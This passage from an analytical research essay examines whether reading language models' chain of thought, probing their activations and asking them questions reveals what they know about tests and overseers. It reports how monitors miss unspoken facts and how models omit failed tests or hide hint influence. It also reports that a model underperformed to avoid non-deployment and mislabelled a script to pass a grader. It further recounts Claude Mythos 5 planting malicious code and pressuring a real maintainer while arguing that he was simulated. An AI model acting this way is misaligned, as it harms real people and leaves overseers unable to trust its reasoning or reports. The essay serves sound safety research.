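There is good evidence that a reader misses little when the model can't do the task without written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found only two earlier experiments that had demonstrably used such tasks, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In both, monitors reading the reasoning did perfectly or almost perfectly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the stronger claim that hard enough tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

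Reading the text has also worked outside experiments. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could piece together what happened. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of hidden codes in the model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

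Models also write down a lot they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and consider it much less dependable than necessity. A reader hoping to see a remark such as "this looks like a test" is mostly relying on propensity.

### What models write about a hint

Hint experiments show how dependable that propensity is, because following a hint takes almost no computation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints cited a professor's opinion, some a stolen answer key, and some what the grader expected. Models gave the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 responses, and Young searched both the reasoning and the answer in each for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "grader".

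| Where the words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in 63% of the responses whose reasoning mentioned it. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Much of this is due to brevity, because the models with the highest rates often answered with a single letter.

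Young's search found no trace of the hint in 11.8% of responses, even with the reasoning included, but this is a poor estimate of how often a hint influences a response without the model admitting it. The figure could be too low, because a word such as "evaluation" can appear in the reasoning for other reasons, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it had any influence. But it could also be too high, because a model may describe the hint in words that Young didn't search for.

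The estimate could also be too high because Young counted every response with the hinted answer as influenced, including those where the model would have made the same mistake without a hint. The results for hints based on a visual pattern suggest that this matters. Models gave the hinted answer in only 186 responses to these hints, and 38% of the 186 didn't mention a pattern, as one would expect if many of them were coincidences.

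The hints about graders are the most relevant to overseers. Of the 2,854 responses that matched one of these hints, 56% had grader-related words only in the reasoning. But the models could read what the grader wanted in the prompt, so they didn't need to work out what the grader could see or what it believed.

### Answers that are there before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how far a model's written reasoning can lag behind its activations. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B easy questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They then cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

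- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer that the first model had settled on, if any.

On easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 easy responses from DeepSeek-R1, or 41%, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the start of the reasoning to the end. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to option B from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

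Boppana and colleagues compared easy and hard questions by measuring how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on, then taking the difference between the two rates. A value near zero means each new stretch of text improved both accuracies about equally.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

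R1's results match what the argument from necessary computation predicts. On hard questions, the answer emerged in its activations and in its text at about the same rate. GPT-OSS fits the prediction less well, since about half of the gap between its activations and its text remained on hard questions.

Part of the gap comes from how the experiment worked. To keep the reader from solving the question itself, the researchers let it reply that the model had not settled on an answer yet, whereas the probe always had to give its best guess. Some of the text also reflected R1's actual reasoning. Statements that R1 was backtracking or reconsidering appeared more than twice as often per step when the probe was less sure of its answer.

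Which questions are easy also depends on the model. The probe could read the full-sized R1's answers from its activations earlier than those of smaller models trained to imitate it, probably because R1 started with more knowledge. As models improve, more questions become easy in this sense, and a reader learns less from the models' written reasoning. However, the probe predicted only which of four letters the model would choose, and a belief about an overseer may be easier or harder to find.

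### When the text is necessary but the fact is missing

A model may need to write out reasoning to complete a task, but not to use the fact a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis in which the model has to write out conversions of laboratory values but can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass.

They tested this on hard questions, including one set in which a model had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 pieces of information. They removed one piece at a time and recorded how often the model still gave the right diagnosis. From this they calculated the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the missing piece must have influenced:

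R = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / accuracy with it

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't. R is then 0.2, so sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. If the reasoning is a good guide to what influenced the answer, the patient's sex should appear as a reason in at least a fifth of those cases.

Bürger and colleagues studied cases where Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either as a reason. The model could not have been justifying an answer it already had, because it had almost no chance of reaching the right diagnosis without the reasoning.

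Most of the influence of these facts must have come before the model settled on an answer, by nudging the reasoning in ways that the text didn't reveal. To test whether the model instead took the facts into account in one final step, the researchers took reasoning it had written without the fact and found the point where it settled on an answer. They then inserted the fact into the prompt, keeping the reasoning and its activations unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

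This makes the argument much weaker for facts about overseers. A coding agent may have to write pages of reasoning to finish a job, but knowing that nobody will open the log could influence its choices throughout without the agent ever writing that down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning on a hard task might look benign while the incriminating part stayed hidden.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work again for long plans, where a model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on the fact in question, as an agent would if it were working out what its reviewer might find next, but they have not tested this. They also studied only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, and their method cannot penalise a model that lists every fact as a reason.

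### More computation without writing

Models are quickly getting better at working things out before they write anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes tests of OpenAI's model on 37 benchmarks with no written reasoning. One benchmark had 4,500 false-belief questions of the Sally-Anne type, each to be answered with a single token. GPT-6 Astra got 99% right, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. This model, at least, can work out a simple false belief without written reasoning.

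The testers estimate that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. For GPT-5.5, the figure was about three minutes. The estimate for Astra is rough. It got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate rises to two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. Some readers of the results objected to the method.

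The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how much planning a model can do in one pass, because a person may spend half an hour on something the model mostly remembers. Astra solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, a similar number puzzle. Both require building each deduction on earlier ones. Hiding something from a reviewer all afternoon is probably more like solving these puzzles than like recall.

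Astra's improvement may be partly due to recurrent depth, an architecture that Fortune reports OpenAI used. The network sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces each token. In the earlier example, using the 60 layers four times would allow 240 steps between tokens instead of 60.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of such loops on small open models. They gave the models a suggested answer, told them to hide its influence, and scored how well a monitor could detect that influence in the reasoning. When they doubled the loops in one model from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 78% to 42% on logic puzzles, by 17 points on science questions and by 11 points on engineering questions. The other five tasks showed no such decline. Another looped model scored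 about as well as ordinary models of similar size or depth, or better. More loops can make reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks, but a looped design doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning unreadable.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

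Developers may be able to reduce how much a reader misses. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning made them easier to monitor in several settings, and that this included models whose reasoning had become less informative. It is not yet clear how well these gains last through further training.

### What a silent transcript is worth

An invented example shows how little a reader can conclude when a model doesn't mention that it is being tested. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts from a safety test, and the model recognised the test in 200 of them but said so in only 60. Of the 940 transcripts that don't mention the test, the model still recognised it in 140, or about 15%. Finding no mention of the test therefore lowers the probability that the model recognised it only from 20% to about 15%.

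If r is the share of transcripts with recognition and s is the share of those in which the model mentions it, then:

share of silent transcripts with recognition = r(1 − s) / (1 − rs)

This assumes the model never claims to recognise a test when it hasn't. With r fixed at 20%, the result depends heavily on s.

| Share of recognitions that the model mentions | Silent transcripts | Silent transcripts with recognition |
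|---|---|---|
| 5% | 990 | 190 (19%) |
| 30% | 940 | 140 (15%) |
| 60% | 880 | 80 (9%) |
| 90% | 820 | 20 (2%) |

A reader can't work out s from the text alone, because the text shows only the recognitions that the model mentioned. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found a written remark in about one in 23 of the turns with clear internal signs, which would put that model near the top row.

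Developers sometimes discard the transcripts that mention a test and trust the rest. Suppose the model in the example misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. It misbehaves in 80 of the 1,000 runs, or 8%. Discarding the 60 transcripts that mention a test raises the figure to 8.5%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap between 8% and 10%.

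OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison with real data, in which the company replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, while Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. To see whether the awareness explained the better behaviour, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned an evaluation. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags.

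So stated recognition of tests doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but unstated recognition still could, if Astra also recognises more tests without saying so. Also, OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Astra may well be the better-behaved model, but this comparison can't show that.

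### Reading the activations as well

An activation-based monitor checks a model's activations for warning signs as the model works, so it can detect things the model never writes. In the invented example, suppose such a monitor catches 70% of the 140 silent recognitions and wrongly flags 4% of the 800 transcripts without recognition. It would flag 98 transcripts correctly and 32 by mistake. The remaining 810 transcripts would contain 42 silent recognitions, about 5% of them, down from 15% before monitoring.

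Monitors have shown some of this promise in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* were also well calibrated: predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

Boppana and colleagues could check that because each model eventually gave an answer. Without a similar check for test recognition, a developer wouldn't know whether a monitor caught 70% of cases or 30%. Good probes can also be hard to build. In *Reasoning Theater*, simple probes that read a single token did little better than guessing, and only probes that combined information from many tokens worked.

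False alarms become a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. If 10 out of 100,000 ordinary coding sessions involve a cover-up, a monitor with the same error rates would catch seven of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Developers would need a much lower false-alarm rate or a quick way to check each flag.

Developers are investing in these monitors mainly because they expect written reasoning to become less informative. OpenAI thinks Astra's results make it more important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now focuses on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of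 defence.

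## Is an unspoken belief a concealed one?

Suppose a probe shows that the coding agent has registered that its reviewer hasn't opened the log, yet the agent never mentions it. People leave most of what they know unsaid, and rarely to mislead anyone, so the agent's silence doesn't by itself show that it is hiding something. The silence has at least five possible explanations, and we should expect to observe different things under each.

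| Why the agent might be silent | What else we should observe |
|---|---|
| It cannot put the fact into words | It stays silent however we ask, even when honesty pays, although probes can read the fact and the fact affects its work |
| It holds the fact too weakly | It mentions the fact more often as the internal signal gets stronger |
| It finds the fact irrelevant to the task | It mentions the fact readily when asked, and would have written the same summary without it |
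| Training has made such remarks rare | Earlier versions of the model made them, and it now leaves out harmless remarks of the same kind too |
| It withholds the fact to mislead | Whether it speaks depends on who will read the text and what an admission would cost |

A model probably leaves many beliefs unspoken because they are irrelevant. A model that notices a question is formatted like an exam has no more reason to mention it than a student has to mention the typeface. But a belief that determines whether the model includes a failed test in its summary is clearly relevant to the task, so irrelevance can't fully explain why the model doesn't mention it.

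### Unaware, or merely unsure?

An agent that cannot report a fact and an agent that only half-suspects it may produce the same transcript. Ruffman and colleagues distinguished these cases in three-year-olds by letting them bet on their answers. The children bet heavily, which was evidence against a half-held suspicion.

A model could bet too. Suppose the agent has to say whether a job is real or staged, and then stake an amount s between 0 and 1. It wins s if it is right, loses s if it is wrong, and pays a fee of s²/2 either way. If it gives its answer a probability p of being right, its expected gain is:

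(2p − 1)s − s²/2

The agent's expected winnings after the fee are highest when it stakes s = 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being right and is at least one half. An agent that is 99% sure should stake 0.98, and one that is 70% sure should stake only 0.4. Without the fee, an agent trying to win as much as possible would stake everything on any answer it thought more likely right than wrong, so its doubts would not show in the stake.

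Researchers would need to compare runs with the same visible text but different activations, which they can produce by steering. If the agent always answers "real" but bets less on that answer as they strengthen the signal for "staged", the signal is affecting its confidence, and the agent is unsure rather than unaware. If its bets stay high while its work changes, it resembles the three-year-olds. Researchers would also have to check that ordinary reasons for doubt make the agent bet less, as Ruffman's team did with the children.

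Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a similar experiment. He altered part of the computation in eight open models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs with no alteration. The answers were no better than guesses (AUROC 0.5007). One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time but was less confident in it when its computation had been altered. Its confidence separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

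The children's bets showed no such doubt. But Qwen's lower confidence isn't necessarily a faint awareness of the change, because disturbing a network might lower its confidence in any answer.

Betting also reveals what an agent believes only if the agent bets honestly. An agent that wanted to hide that it had recognized a test could bet heavily that the situation was real and accept the loss. Bets can therefore distinguish an unaware agent from an unsure one, but not from one that is concealing what it knows.

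### Can models report their own states?

People know that they are hungry in a way that nobody watching them does. Philosophers call this privileged access. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a language model without it can report on itself only by making inferences that an outsider could also make. The evidence that models have privileged access is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. But a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

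The best-known test is concept injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He added the difference to the model's activations, told it that researchers might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the injected word, because a later report could have been based on the word in its own output.

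Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models Lindsey tested reported one. At low strengths, the models usually detected nothing, as we would expect if they held the concept too weakly. But they also missed some concepts at strengths where they detected others, so weakness doesn't explain every failure.

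Detecting an injected concept is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Some of its reports may reflect a general push towards answering "yes", because under similar steering it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

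Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people detect something unusual in their minds and then make up what it is. An agent like this might report that something about a job seemed odd and then give the wrong reason.

Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) provides the clearest case for inability. Other researchers had found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Ferrara added that direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed.

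- Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials.
- Probes could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the models began their reports.
- The direction changed behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under "pain", and in 16–29% under "sadness".

Weak steering is an unlikely explanation, since Ferrara tested the smaller models at four strengths and they almost never named pain at any of them. The label "pain" might be wrong, though. When steered models completed the phrase "I feel:", they often wrote words such as "guilty" or "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. They may have had nothing to report that they would call pain, but they also didn't report that anything had changed.

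"Cannot" may also be too strong. After a little training, the smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task. But when Ferrara trained models to report some states and tested them on others, the skill mostly did not carry over. Training seems to have taught the models to report particular states, rather than released a general ability they had been holding back.

None of these experiments asked models to report what they represented about an overseer. Injected concepts are also artificial, and a model may be better or worse at reporting a fact it worked out from its instructions.

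### When training produces the "no"

Some models register an injected concept internally but deny it when asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But when the researchers estimated the answer from the model's intermediate layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% a few layers before the end. The last two or three layers then greatly reduced it.

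A document explaining how a model might detect an injection raised the final detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms stayed below 1%. This suggests the model had the information but a default answer was overriding it. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B much less accurate, so no standard prompt will reveal what any given model has detected.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible source of such a default in Gemma3-27B. Features called gates push the model towards answering "no", and other features switch the gates off when they detect an injection. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests had also taught them to deny having internal states. When they removed the direction associated with refusal, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

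Training a model to say "no" also makes its "yes" informative. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Removing a trained denial doesn't always produce a report. Ferrara tested a version of Qwen that didn't insist, as Qwen usually does, that an AI has no feelings, and it still didn't name the injected pain.

A trained default of this kind could explain why a model rarely mentions tests or graders, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. o3's written reasoning about oversight fell sharply before its release, which fits this explanation. It would also fit a model that had learned to conceal such thoughts. Knowing whether harmless remarks of the same kind disappeared too would help distinguish the two.

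### Why asking afterwards settles little

If researchers ask the agent why it left out the failed test, it may work out an answer only then, drawing on the whole transcript, including the failure and its own summary.

Lindsey therefore requires that a state influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models' reports failed this requirement. The researchers asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models' answers followed the style of the text they had written rather than the actual setting, and another model reading the same text guessed the temperature just as well.

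One remedy is to count only what the model can report beyond what its text reveals. In the pain experiments, Ferrara also asked the same model his questions with the altered text but without the altered activations. The two reports gave the same category in 99.7% of trials for Llama and all trials for Qwen, so the internal state had added almost nothing.

The agent might also know the reason and not give it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted into the model's written reasoning a reason for leaving out an obvious choice. The reasons ranged from plausible ones, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, to extreme ones, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. They then asked the model why the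 name was missing.

| Model | Admitted a plausible reason | Admitted an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Both kinds of reason were inserted into the same part of the reasoning, so an inability to report can't easily explain the gap in reporting between them. In place of the embarrassing reasons, the models gave respectable ones, such as wanting a variety of fields. We would expect this selectivity if the models were concealing their reasons. But a model trained never to express hatred of humans might avoid expressing it even in a confession, and the models may not have treated the inserted reason as their own. The gap shows that how embarrassing a reason is affects whether the models report it, but it doesn't show that they meant to mislead.

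Questions about a model's general habits have a similar problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of how they would behave barely correlated with what they did (+0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general, but the correlation was still only +0.16, so the models seemed to be describing assistants in general rather than themselves.

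OpenAI has tried to remove the incentive to lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a report after its answer and rewarding that report only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its original reward even if it admits the cheating. After this training, models were more likely to admit specific failures.

One exception is a test in which the model learned that its overseers planned not to deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it wanted to stay below the limit. A judge can check a wrong answer against the transcript but has much less evidence for checking a motive. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly to what they ask about and leave out what they didn't think to ask.

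### What counts as deception

Whether a silent model deceives anyone depends partly on how we define deception. Lying is traditionally defined as saying something you believe to be false with the intention that the listener believe it. This requires a good deal of theory of mind, since the liar must aim to influence what the listener will believe.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a way that researchers can test through behaviour. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not believe the claim. In the paper's example, a weak player defends its position as a strong one would, and its opponent decides not to attack. The weak player intended this decision because it would have retreated if the opponent were certain not to attack.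 Under this definition, the deceiver must intend the other's decision but doesn't have to represent the belief behind it.

Other definitions leave out intention. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), sets three conditions: the receiver's action could benefit the system, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the system's own. The last condition still requires the system to believe something, but that belief need not be about the receiver.

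The definitions give different verdicts on the label No_macro_used, which Claude Mythos Preview set to "True" in a script that used macros.

| Definition | What the model must represent about the grader | Was the label deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional lying | That the grader will believe the label | Only if the model meant the grader to believe it |
| Intentionally causing a decision | That the label affects the grader's decision | Only if it fooled the grader, and the model would have been content to drop it had approval been certain |
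| Systematically causing false beliefs | Nothing | Yes, if such labels regularly fool graders and this helps the model score well |
| Benefiting from a belief that conflicts with one's own | Nothing | Yes, if a grader believed it and acted on it, since a possible benefit is enough |

The behavioural version defines belief by how an agent acts, so it could apply even if the grader was only a program, which may seem to have no beliefs to falsify. Such a program could count as believing the script has no macros if it approves the script as it would approve one without them.

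Under the two definitions of deception that don't require intention, it doesn't matter whether the label was a deliberate trick or a habit that training had rewarded. Silence could also count as deceptive under these definitions, even if the model never aimed to hide anything. For example, developers might reward a model for reasoning that contains no suspicious remarks, and monitors might then wrongly conclude that it has not considered its overseers.

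If a model intends to deceive, evidence of that intention should appear before it does so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such evidence after rigging a tool that Claude Opus 4.6 used for a simple sum. The tool returned 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis supported this by showing that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

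By the same standard, the macro case remains open, because the descriptions of a trick came from the label's own tokens and don't show whether a plan came before the label.

### Does the inner story matter?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often credit models with beliefs and intentions that the evidence doesn't support. The team, from UK AISI, compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and ran few controls.

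In one example, a model playing an assistant at an electric car company had to write favourable comments about the company. When it later had to report any unethical requests in an audit, it didn't mention this one. Researchers called the omission spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model's ability to pick out transcripts of evaluations does not show that it "knows" it is being evaluated. A network that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not know whether its own computer is indoors. This objection is strong against studies that ask a model to classify transcripts, but weaker against experiments in which changing a model's recognition of a test changes its behavior.

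They also compare a model to an actor. We learn little about an actor's desires, or how he will behave off stage, from watching him play a gangster convincingly.

People who define deception by its effects can accept all of this and still see the same danger, because an agent that is only playing a character who hides failed tests still leaves a real reviewer with faulty software. *AI Deception* (2023) adds that the false beliefs in its examples are not coincidences, because they help produce outcomes that the systems' training promoted. There is also a practical case for speaking of beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this is the best way to predict it, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a "strategy" for explaining behaviour.

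The effects-based view is right about the damage in a single case. Summerfield and colleagues also say they want stricter methods because they take the danger seriously. But an agent's reason for omitting something affects what it will do next. Suppose two agents have each left 20 failed tests out of their summaries for a reviewer who never opens the log. One omits failures out of habit, while the other omits whatever the reviewer can't see. Their records are identical until she starts opening the log. The first agent then keeps omitting failures, and she catches it. The second starts reporting them and seems to have improved, but goes back to omitting them once she stops looking.

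## How should tests of situational awareness and deception be designed and read?

A test must vary what the reviewer looks at to distinguish an agent that omits failures out of habit from one that omits whatever the reviewer can't see. Many current tests measure a model's statements about its situation, or what its written reasoning suggests about its intentions, and aren't designed to make this distinction.

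### What current tests measure

In a question-based test of situational awareness, researchers ask a model what it is, or whether somebody is testing it, and score the answers. The score measures what the model reports. It can be too low, because some models register a fact internally and deny it by default. It can also be too high, because the question may prompt an inference the model had not made. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the fact.

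In many tests of deception, a person or another model searches the tested model's written reasoning for a plan to mislead. This method misses a model that acts on a fact about its reviewer without writing that fact down. It can also find a plan where there was none, if the model is playing a role or misdescribing its own reasons.

One incident shows how far a model's actions, answers and reasoning can diverge. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated part of the test, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to it.

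*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident without an internet connection. An agent on a long job periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

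After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have passed a question-based test of whether it knew whom it was attacking. Three-year-olds showed the opposite split between answers and behavior, looking at the right place but giving the wrong answer. The replay can't show whether Mythos 5 already represented the harm when it attacked or worked it out only when asked. The size of the split also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear split.

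A reader looking for malice in the reasoning could also have misread it. When asked, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue, and they call this motivated reasoning. When they questioned the model after every turn, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. But a second model judged that the results of the commands suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs.

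If Mythos 5 believed its own bad argument, its statement about the maintainer was a mistake, not a lie, but we can't tell from the text alone which it was. The problem also affects monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model in a similar incident, because the faulty reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

### Three reviewers and four measurements

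An experiment adapted from the ones with children would keep the coding agent's job the same, with its noon note and the later failure in the log, and change only what the reviewer has seen. The agent writes its closing summary knowing that she will approve the work only if she thinks the tests pass. There would be three versions:

- **Up to date:** she has read the noon note and the final log.
- **Outdated:** she has read the noon note but not the log.
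- **Uninformed:** she has just taken over the job and has seen neither.

The researchers count how often the summary doesn't mention the tests. Suppose the agent wants approval and tracks what the reviewer believes. Silence then works only with the outdated reviewer, who will go on thinking that the tests pass. The uninformed reviewer has no result to rely on and would have to ask for one. But an agent with the rule "leave out failures that the reader did not see" would be silent with both. An agent that reacts to a surface cue, such as the word "approval" in its instructions, would be silent equally often with all three reviewers.

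The numbers in this table are invented. They show the share of summaries that don't mention the tests.

| Reviewer | Agent tracks belief | Agent uses a "did not see" rule | Agent reacts to a surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Outdated | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uninformed | 5% | 60% | 60% |

Two differences summarise the result:

belief effect = silence with the outdated reviewer − silence with the uninformed reviewer

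access effect = silence with the uninformed reviewer − silence with the up-to-date reviewer

The belief tracker has a belief effect of 55 points and no access effect, while the agent with the rule has the reverse. The two agents would look identical without the uninformed reviewer, who corresponds to the ignorant bear in the experiment with children.

An honest agent would mention the failure to everyone, so looking for omissions would not show what it tracks. Researchers should therefore also count how often the summary corrects the noon note, for example by warning that its result no longer holds. Only the reviewer with outdated information needs that warning. All three sets of instructions should mention the note, so that the word "noon" can't serve as a cue. A fourth version, with the talkative colleague, would help distinguish tracking beliefs from following the simpler rule about what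 people last saw.

In each version, the researchers would take four measurements.

- **Action:** what the summary includes.
- **Activations:** whether a probe trained on other jobs can tell the three reviewers apart, and whether steering between those states changes the summary.
- **Written reasoning:** whether the agent mentions what the reviewer has seen or thinks.
- **Direct answer:** what the agent replies when asked what she thinks about the tests. The researchers should ask this in a separate copy of the run, since the question could change the summary.

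The interesting result would be a large belief effect in runs whose reasoning never mentions what the reviewer knows, together with steering that changes the summary in the predicted direction. Asking the agent directly what the reviewer believes then helps interpret that omission. If the agent answers correctly, it can at least work out the belief when asked. If it answers wrongly even when honesty would benefit it, it looks more like the three-year-olds.

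The number of runs matters because real effects will probably be smaller than 55 points. With n runs per version and silence rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on a difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For rates near 50%, 25 runs per version give a margin of error of 28 percentage points, and 400 runs give 7. With 25 runs per version, Järviniemi and colleagues could show that Mythos 5 kept attacking under all 16 edits, but they could easily miss a moderate belief effect.

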